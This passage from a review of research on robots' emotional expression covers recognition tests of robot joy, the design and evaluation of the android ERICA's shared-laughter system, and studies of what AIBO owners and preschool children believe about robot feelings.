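Asking people to choose from a list of emotions also reveals that the robot is supposed to be showing one. Gácsi and colleagues avoided this at first by asking student volunteers, who were told nothing about the study's purpose, to write down briefly what was happening in each clip. Depending on the clip, between 12 and 57 per cent named or implied an inner state in the robot, for instance by writing that it was happy or was threatening somebody. The others described its movements or made up a scene, such as watering plants.

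The researchers then handed out a list of five options and showed the clips again. This time 77 per cent chose "joy" for the robot's joyful clip, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People who had mentioned an inner state without prompting were about as accurate then as they were with the list. So the list seems mainly to have prompted people to name an emotion when they would otherwise have described a machine moving its arm. Half the volunteers had seen the dog clips first, which made them better at reading the robot.

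Joy was also the only pleasant emotion on that list, which otherwise offered fear, anger, sadness and a neutral state. A viewer who vaguely sensed that the robot was in a good mood could therefore only choose joy.

In 2026, Rogel and colleagues used a much finer list of emotions to test Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot with a movable head, a rotating base and two antennae, but no facial expressions. They showed 100 people in Britain and the United States ten clips with sound, each about ten seconds long, and asked them to pick from a wheel of 20 emotions. Only 17.2 per cent picked "joy" for the joyful clip, but guessing would give about 5 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent in a six-option test. In total, 79.8 per cent picked a pleasant emotion. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, since about half the wheel is pleasant, so the result suggests that many of the "wrong" answers were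 near misses.

The tests gave these results for displays meant to look happy:

| Study | Display | How people answered | Chance | Gave the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gácsi and colleagues | PeopleBot, joy | Five options | 20% | 77% |
| Macdonald and colleagues | Happy chirps | Six options | 17% | 61% |
| Ghafurian and colleagues | MiRo, happy | Eleven options, several answers allowed | No fixed figure | 55% |
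| Lakatos and colleagues | MogiRobi with the ball it "liked" | In their own words | No fixed figure | 48% |
| Rogel and colleagues | Reachy Mini, amusement | Twenty options | 5% | 43% |
| Rogel and colleagues | Reachy Mini, joy | Twenty options | 5% | 17% |

The robots, clips and participants all differ, so the table can't show which robot is the most expressive. Even the open-ended question that Lakatos and colleagues used gave participants a hint, because it asked about the robot's emotions towards the ball. Still, a claim that people recognise a robot's joy "77 per cent of the time" means little without the list of answers they chose from.

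Viewers rarely recognised Reachy Mini's quieter kinds of happiness, with only 3.1 per cent identifying "pleasure" and 1 per cent "love". Most people picked an unpleasant emotion for both clips, whereas everyone who picked an emotion for the amusement clip picked a pleasant one. The animations themselves may partly explain this, but calm contentment is probably hard to show on a robot with so few moving parts. A designer who wants people to see pleasure therefore has a reason to make the robot lively, even when a quiet response would suit the moment better.

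### Recognising a display and believing it

Recognising a display as "happy" is different from believing that the robot is happy. Rogel and colleagues asked people what the robot was trying to portray, and someone can answer "amusement" while being certain that the robot feels nothing. The ratings fit this distinction. On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers gave the amused robot 5.20 for warmth and the angry one 2.29, but their ratings of how alive, natural, real and humanlike it seemed stayed between 3.02 and 3.44 across the clips.

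A "correct" answer in these tests is the one the designers intended. This was partly true even of the dog in the study by Gácsi and colleagues, which was following its trainer's commands, much as an actor would. The researchers also dubbed another dog's voice onto its sad clip. Viewers who answered "sadness" correctly identified the performance, whatever the dog felt. To find out what people believe about a robot's feelings, researchers need to ask different questions, such as those they have asked AIBO's owners and children.

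People do not necessarily like a display just because they can read it. Yip and Macdonald (2026), in *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing?*, worked with Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a swinging tail. They gave it five faces and five kinds of sound using augmented-reality headsets, which add computer images and sounds to a view of the real world. The University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) reports that 24 volunteers ranked the combinations by how clearly they expressed emotion, how much empathy they aroused and how well the faces and sounds fitted together.

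Faces conveyed emotion better than sounds did. Human voices were easier to read than cat noises, but the volunteers liked them less. The volunteers said that reading the robot's emotions correctly was very important to them, but readability had little influence on which designs they preferred. Faces in the style of Japanese animation did as well as animal faces. Yip suggests this may be because they can be more expressive than a real animal's face.

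### The sound of a robot's laugh

A laugh is harder to design than a chirp, because everyone knows what laughter sounds like. For *Humanoid robots laughing in response to a joke* (2009), Becker-Asano, Kanda and colleagues filmed two robots, Robovie II and Robovie R2, reacting to the end of a joke. Each robot tilted its head back, lifted its arms, laughed and said "Ariehen!", Japanese for "unbelievable". Only the laugh varied. Five of the six laughs came from recordings of Japanese women making small talk. The sixth was one of those five with its pitch raised by 25 per cent, because the researchers thought a childlike laugh would suit the robots.

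Six laughs make 15 pairs. For each pair, viewers chose the video in which the robot behaved more naturally. Fifty people judged one robot and 34 judged the other, with four people taking part in both surveys. Each laugh appeared in five pairs, so its score could range from 0 to 5, with 2.5 as the average. The clear favourite, a laugh of six short bursts, scored about 3.6. The same laugh at the higher pitch scored 2.04 and was among the three least natural.

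This does not necessarily conflict with the PeopleBot study, in which a raised pitch helped make a chirp joyful, because Becker-Asano and colleagues asked what looked natural, and a laugh can sound both joyful and unnatural. People can also compare a robot's laugh with the thousands of real laughs they have heard, but they have no such standard for a robot's chirp. Shibata avoided a similar problem by making Paro a seal, an animal few people know well, rather than a cat. Becker-Asano and colleagues also raised the laugh's pitch without changing its length, and a child's laugh presumably differs from a woman's in more than pitch.

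The choice of robot made little difference, except that one very breathy laugh seemed even less natural on Robovie R2. Participants from Asia, America and Europe all preferred the same laugh. The Americans disliked the childlike laugh more than the Asians did (1.45 against 2.42). These groups had only 22 and 24 people, though, so the gap may not mean much. Some viewers said any male laugh would have suited the robots better than the women's laughs they heard.

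### The face and body of a laughing android

The more human a robot looks, the more people expect its face and body to move when it laughs. To work out how the android ERICA should move, engineers studied about 1,000 stretches of laughing speech from twelve people in conversation. The corners of the mouth rose in more than 90 per cent of them, the cheeks rose in 79 per cent, and the eyes narrowed or closed in 59 per cent. In five speakers the engineers examined more closely, the smile usually began at the same time as the laugh but lasted about 1.2 seconds longer, and it often ended with a blink.

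The engineers turned these observations into rules for the android ERICA. Its mouth and eyes begin to smile when the laugh starts and return to rest one second after it stops. Its head rises and falls with the pitch of the voice, by about one degree per semitone. During longer laughs, its upper body also tilts by up to about 10 degrees. Between laughs, ERICA keeps a faint smile because its neutral face had looked scary during cheerful conversation.

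Twelve people then rated videos of ERICA with some of these movements switched off. They found the laughter unnatural when the face moved but the head kept still. Moving the head raised the ratings to slightly natural, and adding the faint smile and the body movement raised them further. The body movement helped more in a conversation with amused laughter than in one with polite or embarrassed laughter, partly because the amused laughs were longer. So an android that moves only its face may look acceptable during a short social laugh but wrong during a hearty one.

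### Laughs that fit and laughs that don't

The same laugh can come across as friendly, cruel or alarming depending on what happened just before it. In *Robot Laughter*, Zhang, Hei and colleagues (2024) had NAO, a small humanoid robot, tell four kinds of joke. They chose a laugh to suit each kind: joyful for friendly jokes, sarcastic for aggressive ones, relieved for jokes that made light of the joker's own troubles, and embarrassed for jokes in which the joker made fun of themselves. In an online survey, people rated the robot's humour significantly higher when the laugh matched the joke than when it didn't. Gestures to go with the laugh also helped.

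In *Robot Humor*, Mirnig, Stadler and colleagues (2016) varied who laughed at whom. Their 22 participants watched NAO taunt an iCat, a robot that can't walk but has an expressive face, with insults such as "rusty bucket". NAO then walked off, tripped and fell. In different versions, NAO laughed at itself, the iCat laughed at NAO, both laughed or neither did. After each version, participants rated how much they liked each robot on a scale from 1 to 5.

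In the paper's ratings, people preferred the iCat to NAO in every version, including those in which the iCat gloated, presumably because NAO had been so rude. The abstract instead reports that people liked a robot with a kindly form of humour significantly more than its gloating partner. The iCat scored 4.07 and NAO 2.00 when neither robot laughed, and 3.64 and 2.35 when both did. Neither robot's own score changed significantly, but the gap between them narrowed significantly, from 2.07 points to 1.29.

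Gloating alone can't explain the iCat's lower ratings, because its score was almost the same when only NAO laughed (3.89) as when only the iCat did (3.90). The result modestly supports the idea that laughter can soften a bad impression, but it provides little evidence about whether laughing at oneself does this better than gloating. Mirnig and colleagues also mention an experiment by Sjöbergh and Araki in which a second robot listened to the jokes. People found the jokes funnier when this robot laughed than when it did nothing, but booing had the same effect, so part of the benefit of a robot's laugh may come from its reacting at all.

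A laugh with no apparent cause can be frightening. In early 2018, people who owned smart speakers with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, reported that it sometimes laughed unprompted. Many found this creepy, especially when they were alone or in bed. Amazon said Alexa occasionally misheard other speech as the command "Alexa, laugh". The company replaced the command with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which was longer and harder to mishear. It also had Alexa reply "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing, so people would know why a laugh was coming even if Alexa had misheard them.

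## How the android ERICA decides when to laugh with someone

Alexa's laughs frightened people partly because nothing had prompted them. Inoue and colleagues at Kyoto University designed the android ERICA to laugh only right after the other person has laughed, which should avoid this problem. They chose shared laughter because a robot can join in without fully understanding the conversation. They compare the robot to someone hearing a foreign language. If the speaker suddenly laughs, the listener may feel like laughing too without knowing why, though sometimes laughing would be a mistake.

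Kyoto University's press release *人と一緒に笑う会話ロボットを開発* (2022) explains that a robot shouldn't answer every laugh. A person describing something that went wrong, for example, may give a wry laugh that doesn't invite anyone to join in. ERICA's software therefore has to detect whether the person has laughed, then choose whether to laugh back and whether to use a mirthful laugh or a social one.

### Earlier machines that laughed back

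Urbain, Niewiadomski and colleagues (2010), in *AVLaughterCycle*, built an early laughing system around Greta, an animated character on a screen. They filmed 24 people watching ten minutes of comedy and collected 1,021 laughs with the accompanying facial movements. When a user laughed, the software measured the sound, found the recorded laugh with the most similar measurements and had Greta perform it. The software treated any sound that stood out enough from the background noise as a laugh, so a cough would presumably have triggered the same response.

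A later character could detect laughs and watched funny film clips with the user. According to preliminary results in *Laugh-aware virtual agent and its impact on user amusement*, people felt more amused with this companion and rated the clips funnier.

*Analysis of Engagement and User Experience with a Laughter Responsive Social Robot* (Türker, Buçinca and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea in live conversation. Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, ran a quiz for 20 pairs of people. With half of the pairs, it responded to any laughter it detected by laughing if it was listening and smiling if it was talking. It ignored laughter from the other half.

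Afterwards the participants rated several statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For "The robot was responsive to my emotional mood", the average was 0.65 when the robot laughed back and −0.35 when it didn't. People also found the conversation more natural when the robot laughed back (0.65 against 0.20). They didn't like the conversation significantly more or find it significantly more entertaining. Türker and colleagues suspect this is because most participants had never met such a robot before and enjoyed themselves either way.

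Greta and Furhat responded to whatever laughs their software picked up. Inoue and colleagues wanted ERICA to be choosier.

### The speed-dating recordings

The software learned from 82 conversations, each 10 to 15 minutes long, between ERICA and male students. The researchers staged them as speed dates because people on a date try to be friendly and so tend to laugh a lot. One of four amateur actresses operated ERICA in each conversation, so the software learned when to laugh from when these women laughed.

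The researchers split the students' speech wherever there was a pause of at least a fifth of a second. This gave 29,896 stretches of speech, of which 2,453 (8.2 per cent) ended in a laugh. They ignored laughs that came earlier in a stretch, because it would have been too late to respond to them by the time the student finished speaking.

They then removed 507 laughs that lasted less than 0.4 seconds and 289 in which the student was laughing back at ERICA. Of the remaining 1,657 laughs, the actress had answered 268 (16.2 per cent) with a laugh of her own within two seconds. About five in six went unanswered, even on a date where both sides were trying to be pleasant. Inoue said that identifying the real cases of shared laughter was the team's biggest challenge (Rejcek, 2022, *Sharing a laugh*).

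Five people sorted the laughs the actresses gave in reply. By majority vote, they labeled 186 as social, or polite, and 82 as mirthful, so the software had more than twice as many examples of polite laughter to learn from as of amused laughter.

### Noticing that someone has laughed

ERICA's laugh detector is a *recurrent neural network*, a program that processes sound in order and carries information forward from each moment to the next. For each moment, it receives the energy in 40 frequency bands. At the end of a stretch of speech, it gives the probability that the person finished with a laugh.

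The researchers repeatedly trained the detector on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest. Its precision was 78.2 per cent, meaning that about four in five of the laughs it reported were real. Its recall was 87.6 per cent, the share of real laughs that it found. A common way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 82.6 per cent, which is similar to the scores of other laugh detectors at the time.

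The detector may do worse in ordinary use, because people laugh less when ERICA runs on its own software. *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* reports that in conversations where ERICA mainly listened, users laughed in 4.00 per cent of their utterances when a hidden person operated the robot, but in only 2.40 per cent when it ran by itself. In practice job interviews, the figures were 2.51 and 0.49 per cent. The recordings span several years and varied topics, so the operator may not explain the whole gap.

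When laughs are rarer, a larger share of the detector's detections will be false alarms. On the speed-dating data, it misclassified about 2.2 per cent of the stretches of speech without a laugh as laughs. Suppose it made errors at the same rates in 1,000 utterances, of which 24 ended in a laugh. It would detect 21 of the 24, but it would also detect about 21 laughs that never happened, so its precision would be about 50 per cent instead of 78. Each false alarm could make ERICA laugh when nobody else has, much as Alexa did.

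### Deciding whether to join in

Once the software has detected a laugh, it decides whether ERICA should respond. It uses *logistic regression*, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Of the 92 inputs, 80 describe how the laugh's energy is spread across frequencies, and 12 describe its pitch and loudness.

None of the inputs includes the words anyone said. Inoue and colleagues tried adding the words that came before the laugh, but this didn't improve the predictions. They left the words out of the final system, partly because recognising speech takes time and introduces errors. As a result, ERICA would respond the same way to a laugh after a joke and an identical-sounding laugh after news of a funeral.

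This is the weakest part of the system. Its precision was 21.2 per cent and its recall 53.4 per cent. In 100 laughs like those in the recordings, the actresses would have answered about 16. The model would answer about 41, including 9 of those 16:

| | Model laughs | Model stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actress laughed back | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Actress did not | 32 | 52 | 84 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

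(I.e. about four in five of the model's laughs would come where the actress had let the moment pass. The figures are rounded so that they add up.)

Inoue and colleagues report an F1 score of 30.3 per cent for the model, compared with 16.2 per cent for random guessing. By this measure, the model is only slightly better than a robot that answered every laugh, which would have a precision of 16.2 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 score of 27.9 per cent. A robot that never laughed would match the actresses 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the model, though it would be useless for sharing laughter.

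The model answered 53 per cent of the laughs that the actresses had answered and about 38 per cent of those they hadn't, so it did learn something about which laughs to answer. *A generative framework for conversational laughter* says the Kyoto team "cleared" the problem of when a robot should laugh, which seems to overstate the result.

These scores may also make ERICA's choices look worse than they would seem to a listener. A laugh counts as wrong if one actress stayed silent, but at many moments in a conversation either laughing or not laughing would be fine. Another actress might have laughed at some of the 32. Researchers have to play the results to people to find out how many of those laughs would bother anyone.

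### Choosing which laugh to give

If ERICA is going to laugh, another logistic regression chooses between a mirthful laugh and a social one. It uses only the pitch and loudness of the person's laugh, because adding the other measurements made it less accurate. The researchers expected that a louder, higher-pitched laugh would tend to call for a mirthful reply.

In choosing between social and mirthful laughs, the model had an average F1 score of 70.2 per cent, compared with 50 for random guessing. It scored higher for social laughs (79.5) than for mirthful ones (60.8). When it chose a mirthful laugh, its choice matched the majority view of the people who had sorted the actresses' laughs only 55 per cent of the time. Overall, it chose the right type in about 73 per cent of cases, whereas always choosing a social laugh would have been right in 69 per cent. After the model chooses a type, ERICA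 plays a recorded laugh of that type, picked at random from a small set.

*I Know Your Feelings Before You Do* (2023) reports that, in a public demonstration, ERICA gave a social laugh when the user's laugh had a flat pitch and moderate loudness, and a mirthful one when it was long and unsteady. ERICA stayed silent when the user laughed only to relieve embarrassment. The researchers rightly put "understood" in quotation marks when describing that silence, because the software had no information about embarrassment and must have been responding to how the laugh sounded. A single demonstration can't show how often ERICA makes the wrong choice.

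### What listeners thought of it

Inoue and colleagues tested the complete system by asking people to listen to recordings. Two men, one of them Inoue, recorded four conversations of 81 to 197 seconds in which they did most of the talking and ERICA listened. The researchers then made two edited versions of each recording, one in which ERICA never laughed and one in which it gave a social laugh every time it detected a laugh.

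Between 30 and 41 people listened to all three versions of a given recording and rated ERICA from 1 to 7 on four questions. Their average ratings for empathy were:

| Recording | Laughs by the man | ERICA's chosen laughs | Chosen laughs | No laughs | A social laugh every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 social | 4.54 | 4.39 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 mirthful | 4.39 | 3.97 | 4.29 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 mirthful | 4.30 | 4.10 | 4.93 |
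| 4 | 12 | 4 mirthful, 3 social | 5.23 | 4.70 | 5.10 |
| All | 26 | 14 | 4.61 | 4.30 | 4.53 |

The system had the highest average scores for empathy, naturalness, human likeness and understanding. But its lead over automatic social laughs was small, at 0.08 points for empathy, and the results varied a lot between recordings.

The first recording is the clearest test of whether selective laughter helps. All of ERICA's laughs in it were social, so the selective version differed from the automatic one only in answering three laughs instead of all six. Raters preferred the selective version to the automatic one on all four questions, but they didn't rate it significantly higher than the version with no laughter, so the benefit seems to have come from avoiding unwanted laughs.

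In the third recording, automatic social laughs scored significantly higher than the system's choices on empathy and human likeness. Inoue and colleagues conclude that the model had failed to predict which laughs to answer. It may also have chosen the wrong type. The system gave two mirthful laughs, while the automatic version gave only social ones, and some raters may have found the mirthful laughs excessive.

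The system did best in the fourth recording, which was the longest and had the most laughter. Raters preferred it to silence on all four questions. They also found it more natural and more humanlike than the automatic version, though the difference in empathy was not significant.

Four short recordings are limited evidence, and one of the two speakers had helped to build the system, so he may have known how to laugh in a way that suited it. The raters also only overheard the conversations, which is different from having a robot laugh at something you have just said. According to Kyoto University's press release, researchers still need to test the effects in real conversations. Khiet Truong, who studies laughter at the University of Twente, made a similar point to Glick in *Horrifying*, warning that laughter at the wrong moment could "crush your relationship" with a robot.

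### Understanding without amusement

Raters judged how much the robot understood what the man was saying, and their average rating rose from 3.92 with no laughter to 4.39 with the system's laughs, the largest gain on any of the four questions. The well-timed laughs made ERICA seem to understand more, even though the laughter software processes no words and the rest of the robot's responses were the same in both versions.

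In Fast Company's *This robot is trying to laugh and express emotions* (2022), Inoue said that ERICA has no sense of humour, but that if it reacts to a laugh, "maybe the user feels [like] she understands something". His colleague Divesh Lala told Glick that the robot "cannot know if what you are saying is funny".

Nobody asked the raters whether ERICA was amused. The closest question was about empathy, a word people can use for considerate behaviour as well as for a feeling. As with the video clips of robots looking happy, the ratings don't show whether anyone believed the robot felt anything.

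Inoue knows exactly how the system works, but he was still moved when ERICA first laughed along with him. In a comment published with the press release, he recalled that it felt "as if our hearts had connected". He added that the system reproduces only a small, superficial part of what people do when they laugh.

A machine's laughter may also influence people's decisions. In Ludusan and Wagner's *Laughter use by virtual agents increases task success* (2025), people watched a virtual estate agent present a flat to a client, and were more likely to recommend the flat when the agent laughed. A human agent's laughter didn't bring the expected benefit, probably because the laughs sounded less natural. Ludusan and Wagner suggest that people are more forgiving of an unnatural laugh from a virtual character.

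### When the joke is on the machine

People often laugh at machines for saying something silly. In 2021, 76 students each chatted for about ten minutes with an experimental version of Alexa designed for conversation. Alexa didn't laugh, but 43 of the students did, 136 times in all. Perkins Booker, Cohn and Zellou found that about half of those laughs (69) came after Alexa had said something out of place (*Linguistic patterning of laughter in human-socialbot interactions*).

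In one chat, Alexa began a joke by asking a student what a dog's favourite food was. The student guessed meat, and Alexa replied, "Meat is a great name for a dog." When another student mentioned not having eaten breakfast, Alexa said that this was awesome.

A robot that answered every laugh would have laughed at these moments too, as if sharing a joke with the student. This might sometimes come across well, since people also laugh at their own mistakes. But a person who does so has noticed the mistake and can correct it, while the robot would carry on talking about a dog called Meat, unaware that anything was wrong.

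ERICA's software could avoid this only if such laughs sounded different from friendlier ones, and they may not. Perkins Booker and colleagues played 56 of the laughs to 25 other people, without the surrounding conversation, and asked how positive each one sounded. Neither the length of a laugh nor whether it was voiced, as in a clear "ha ha", made a significant difference to the ratings. ERICA's software takes much more detailed measurements, so it might detect a difference that these two features miss. But 100 of the 136 laughs lasted less than a second, which leaves the software little sound to measure.

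Some newer tests of conversational AI still treat laughter as praise. *VideoFDB* (2026), a set of tests for systems that can see and hear, includes a scoring guide for moments when the user laughs at something the system said. The guide describes the laugh as positive feedback and gives the system four points out of five for a warm reply that fits the moment, or five for building on the joke. A judge who followed this guide could reward a system that didn't realize the user was laughing at its blunder.

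### Using words, faces and context

An obvious improvement would be to give the robot some idea of what is funny. For *Why Do We Laugh?* (Inoue, Elmers and colleagues, 2025), five people read 900 typed conversations in Japanese and judged whether the other person would laugh at each message. A majority expected a laugh for 14.8 per cent of the messages.

At least one of the five readers disagreed with the others about 93 per cent of the 25,289 messages. All five expected a laugh for only 163 messages, and none expected one for 1,479. If people differ this much even when they can read the whole conversation, no robot could match one person's laughter very closely, so ERICA's low precision looks less surprising.

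The researchers then gave the same task to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Its precision was 41.7 per cent and its recall 44.7, for an F1 score of 43.1. That is clearly better than the 25.8 it would have scored by expecting a laugh after every message. The figures aren't directly comparable with ERICA's, because the readers judged where a laugh seemed likely, while ERICA's software predicted what an actress had done. Newer language models may do better.

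GPT-4o was much better at spotting some kinds of humour than others. It recognised 70 per cent of the cases that defied expectations and 63 per cent of those with self-deprecating jokes, but only 30 per cent of those with nostalgia. In one case that it missed, two people were discussing how they got their calcium, and one remarked that it had been a while since they had heard of Milo, a powdered drink mixed with milk. This breakdown is only a rough guide, because the researchers sorted the cases using explanations that GPT-4o itself had written.

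Words are less useful for predicting an audience's laughter. *Timing In stand-up Comedy* (2026) describes an attempt to predict, second by second in 90 shows, whether a new laugh would begin within the next two seconds, which happened 17 per cent of the time. A model given only the previous ten seconds of laughter had a precision of 22.3 per cent and a recall of 68.2 per cent. Adding the comedian's words and movements barely helped, because an audience that has just been laughing is more likely to laugh again. ERICA's software processes each laugh separately, so tracking how much the person has been laughing might be a simple way to improve it.

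In *SMILE-Next*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) converted video clips into written descriptions of the speech, tone of voice, facial movements and scene, and trained language models on them. The models sorted laughs into mirthful, polite and satirical, where "satirical" also covers awkward and mocking laughter. The best one got 84 per cent right, though many of the clips came from talks, sitcoms and chat shows, where people laugh more obviously than in everyday conversation. A robot with this ability might recognise some of the laughs that Alexa's blunders provoked, which ERICA's two categories don't cover, but it would still have to decide whether to join in.

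Some AI models can also judge from sound alone whether a laugh is genuine. Sahan Hatemo, Katharina Kühne and Oliver Bendel presented a test of this at a robotics conference in July 2026. According to Robophilosophy's *Can MLLMs Distinguish Human Laughter?* (2026), several models did significantly better than chance, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. OpenAI's models tended to label most laughs genuine, while Google's were less likely to do so.

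A robot biased toward taking most laughs as genuine would probably respond too heartily to people who were only being polite. The less capable models also tended to rate higher-pitched laughs as less authentic, so a robot using one of them might laugh less warmly with women and children than with men.

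## What owners and children believe about AIBO's feelings

Recognition tests don't measure what people believe about a robot's feelings, so researchers have studied what AIBO's owners write about their robots and asked children whether AIBO can feel happy. These studies concern how people relate to robots. Kahn, Freier and colleagues (2004), in *Social and moral relationships with robotic others?*, treat this as a separate issue from what robots are.

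### What owners write

In *Hardware companions?*, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003) analyzed 6,438 messages posted in online forums about AIBO. They classed remarks about the robot's electronics as technological, remarks about its eyes or ears as lifelike, remarks about what it wanted or felt as ascribing a mental state, and remarks about its companionship as social rapport.

A single message could fall into several categories. The owner of an AIBO called Spaz wrote of being "fascinated by the technology" at first, then added, "I feel I care about him as a pal". Of the participants, 75 per cent described AIBO as a technology, 60 per cent ascribed mental states to it, 59 per cent wrote of social rapport and 49 per cent called it lifelike in some way. So at least a third must have both described it as a technology and ascribed mental states to it.

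Few owners wrote that AIBO had moral standing, such as deserving respect or having rights. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues later put this at 12 per cent in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, though they give it as a share of postings and the other figures as shares of members. Friedman and her colleagues studied what people chose to write, so an owner's silence about moral standing isn't a denial of it. Nor does it show that owners didn't mean what they wrote about feelings, even though a creature with feelings normally has some claim to decent treatment. People on a forum for dog owners certainly think dogs have feelings, but they probably don't often write that dogs have rights.

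The method also relies on what owners wrote, which is an uncertain guide to what they believed. An owner who writes that the robot is sulking counts as ascribing a mental state to it, whether the remark is sincere, a joke or just the shortest way to describe a robot that doesn't come when called. *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009) reports that the messages came from 182 owners, or about 35 messages each. If one such remark was enough to put an owner in the mental-state category, most owners had many chances to make one.

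These owners were also atypical. They were a tiny fraction of AIBO's buyers, and they had paid more than $1,000 for a robot dog and enjoyed discussing it with strangers. Someone who lost interest in the robot would have had little reason to post.

Enthusiasm can't be the whole explanation. Researchers who later compared owners' forums for three products found lifelike language in 57 per cent of the passages about AIBO, 12 per cent of those about the Roomba vacuum cleaner and 2 per cent of those about the iPad. Roomba owners who post on forums are presumably enthusiasts too. The comparison favoured AIBO, however, because giving a product a name was enough for a passage to count, and people name dogs more readily than tablets.

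Miyazawa and Yoshie (2026), in *Emotional Engagement and Well-Being in Japanese Households Through Aibo*, interviewed five people in Japan who had owned the robot for over a year. The owners saw signs of feeling when AIBO greeted them at the door or approached a person it seemed to prefer, and they thought it looked "sad" after a scolding. They saw individuality when it suddenly wandered off or stopped as if to think. A weighted random choice of the kind in Sony's patents could produce much the same behaviour. The owners likened time at the repair shop to "hospitalization", and some had named the robot after a pet that had died.

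Miyazawa and Yoshie recruited five owners through social media groups and personal contacts, so these owners were probably devoted too. Even devoted owners may have meant only that the robot looked sad.

### Funerals for robot dogs

In 2015 the Kofuku-ji temple in Isumi, in Japan's Chiba Prefecture, held a funeral for 19 AIBOs that no longer worked. Each lay on the altar with a tag naming its home town and family. The head priest, Bungen Oi, said a prayer and said the ritual would let their souls leave their bodies. Donath (2018) describes the service in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* and reports that some people were touched by it, some thought it silly, and others were offended to see such a rite performed for things that had never lived.

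The funeral also had a practical purpose. Sony stopped supporting the old AIBOs in 2014, and the independent repairers who took over eventually had to take spare parts from robots that were beyond repair. They would do this only after someone had honored the robot.

The AIBO funeral is good evidence that owners were attached to their robots, but probably only weak evidence that they thought the robots could feel. In Japan, the custom of *kuyō* involves holding farewell rites for useful objects. Broken sewing needles have their own festival, and there are similar rites for musicians' strings, Kabuki actors' fans and spectacles. Donath traces the custom to Shinto, although the AIBO service took place at a Buddhist temple. Where people hold services for needles, they might well hold one for a robot dog out of gratitude and sadness alone.

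Donath does see an important difference between a robot dog and a needle. Nobody designed the needle to seem to have a mind, so people who thank it have to imagine its personality. AIBO's engineers shaped even the timing of its responses to make it seem sentient. It reacted quickly to a loud noise but paused before responding to some other things, as if thinking them over. Donath argues that it takes effort *not* to see a mind in such a robot, but has no doubt that the owners knew AIBO wasn't alive.

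### What adults say when someone asks them

When researchers ask, most adults say that robot pets feel very little. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how much various things can experience pain and pleasure. Each person saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each of 13 things, drawn at random from a list of 26.

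The highest-rated of the 14 AI systems on the list was Jennie, a robot puppy that responds to touch and sound with realistic movements, facial expressions and noises. Its average rating was 16.87, far below an ant's. The Roomba vacuum cleaner scored 4.86, a plate 3.64 and an adult human 96.93.

An average of about 17 could mean that nearly everyone thinks a robot puppy feels a little, or that a few people think it feels a lot and the rest think it feels nothing. Another survey suggests the second pattern, at least for AI in general. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked American adults in May 2024 how likely it was that any AI system already had subjective experience, defined to include feelings such as pleasure and pain. The average answer was 16 per cent but the median was 5, so a minority with high estimates must have pulled the average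 up. The median among 582 AI researchers was 1 per cent.

People who have only seen a picture of Jennie might change their minds after spending time with a robot pet. In *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) had 19 female students at an American university spend one month getting to know an AIBO (the newer ERS-1000) and another with a Labrador. Each month, the students attended twelve sessions of petting, playing and giving commands.

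The students became more attached to the dogs, and in 79 per cent of their answers across the study they said that a companion robot couldn't be as good as a companion dog. In their written comments, they described the dogs' emotions and attachment as genuine and AIBO's as a manufactured simulation. One student objected that "the human is mainly controlling the robot". The questionnaire invited such comments by asking them to list the features "that make dogs better than robots". They also met the robot in a stall at a research centre, which is very different from having one greet you at the door every evening for years.

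How people talk to a robot is a poor guide to what they think it feels. In another experiment, 111 people each interacted with an AIBO, a robot called Legobot, a dog or a cat. They tended to rate the dog as the most capable, and often talked to it more than others talked to the robots. But people often thought of and spoke to the cat much as they did AIBO, though presumably few of them doubted that a cat has feelings.

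### Preschoolers with a robot dog and a stuffed one

Children are more willing than adults to say that a robot has feelings, but it is harder to know what they mean. *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, by Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, describes a study from 2001 and 2002 in which 80 children spent time with an AIBO and with a stuffed dog called Shanti. Half were roughly three or four years old and half were five or six. The toys were about the same size and both black, and the researchers varied which one came first.

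Each child played freely with each toy for two or three minutes, then kept playing while an interviewer asked questions. To keep the session to about 45 minutes, the researchers split the questions between two groups of children. One group answered questions about biology and mental states, such as "Can AIBO feel happy?" The interviewer might also put down a dog toy and ask whether AIBO would try to get it. The other group answered questions about friendship and morality, such as "Do you think it's OK that I hit AIBO?" All the children said whether they thought each toy was alive.

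On average, 66 per cent of the answers ascribed mental states to AIBO, and 64 per cent to the stuffed dog. These averages cover intentions as well as emotions, so they don't show how many children said AIBO could feel happy. The other results were nearly as close. About a quarter of answers treated AIBO as alive, against a fifth for the stuffed dog. The stuffed dog scored slightly higher on social rapport (82 per cent against 76) and moral standing (67 against 63).

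Children also ascribed mental states to the stuffed dog, which had no emotional display. They could have said yes about both because of the dog shape, the fun of the game, or a wish to please the adult. If the researchers had tested only AIBO, they could have reported that most preschoolers ascribe mental states to a robot that acts happy, and readers would naturally have credited the display.

AIBO's display may still have had an effect, because the percentages could match even if the children's reasons differed. A child might say yes about the stuffed dog as part of a pretend game, and yes about AIBO after watching it perk up at a pat.

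The children did behave very differently towards the two toys. The researchers coded 2,360 pieces of behaviour from video:

| Behaviour | AIBO | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring, such as inspecting it or moving its legs | 221 | 150 |
| Apprehension, such as flinching or backing away | 143 | 1 |
| Affection, such as petting, kissing or hugging | 294 | 310 |
| Mistreatment, such as hitting or throwing | 39 | 184 |
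| Animating it, such as making it hop or giving it a voice | 20 | 207 |
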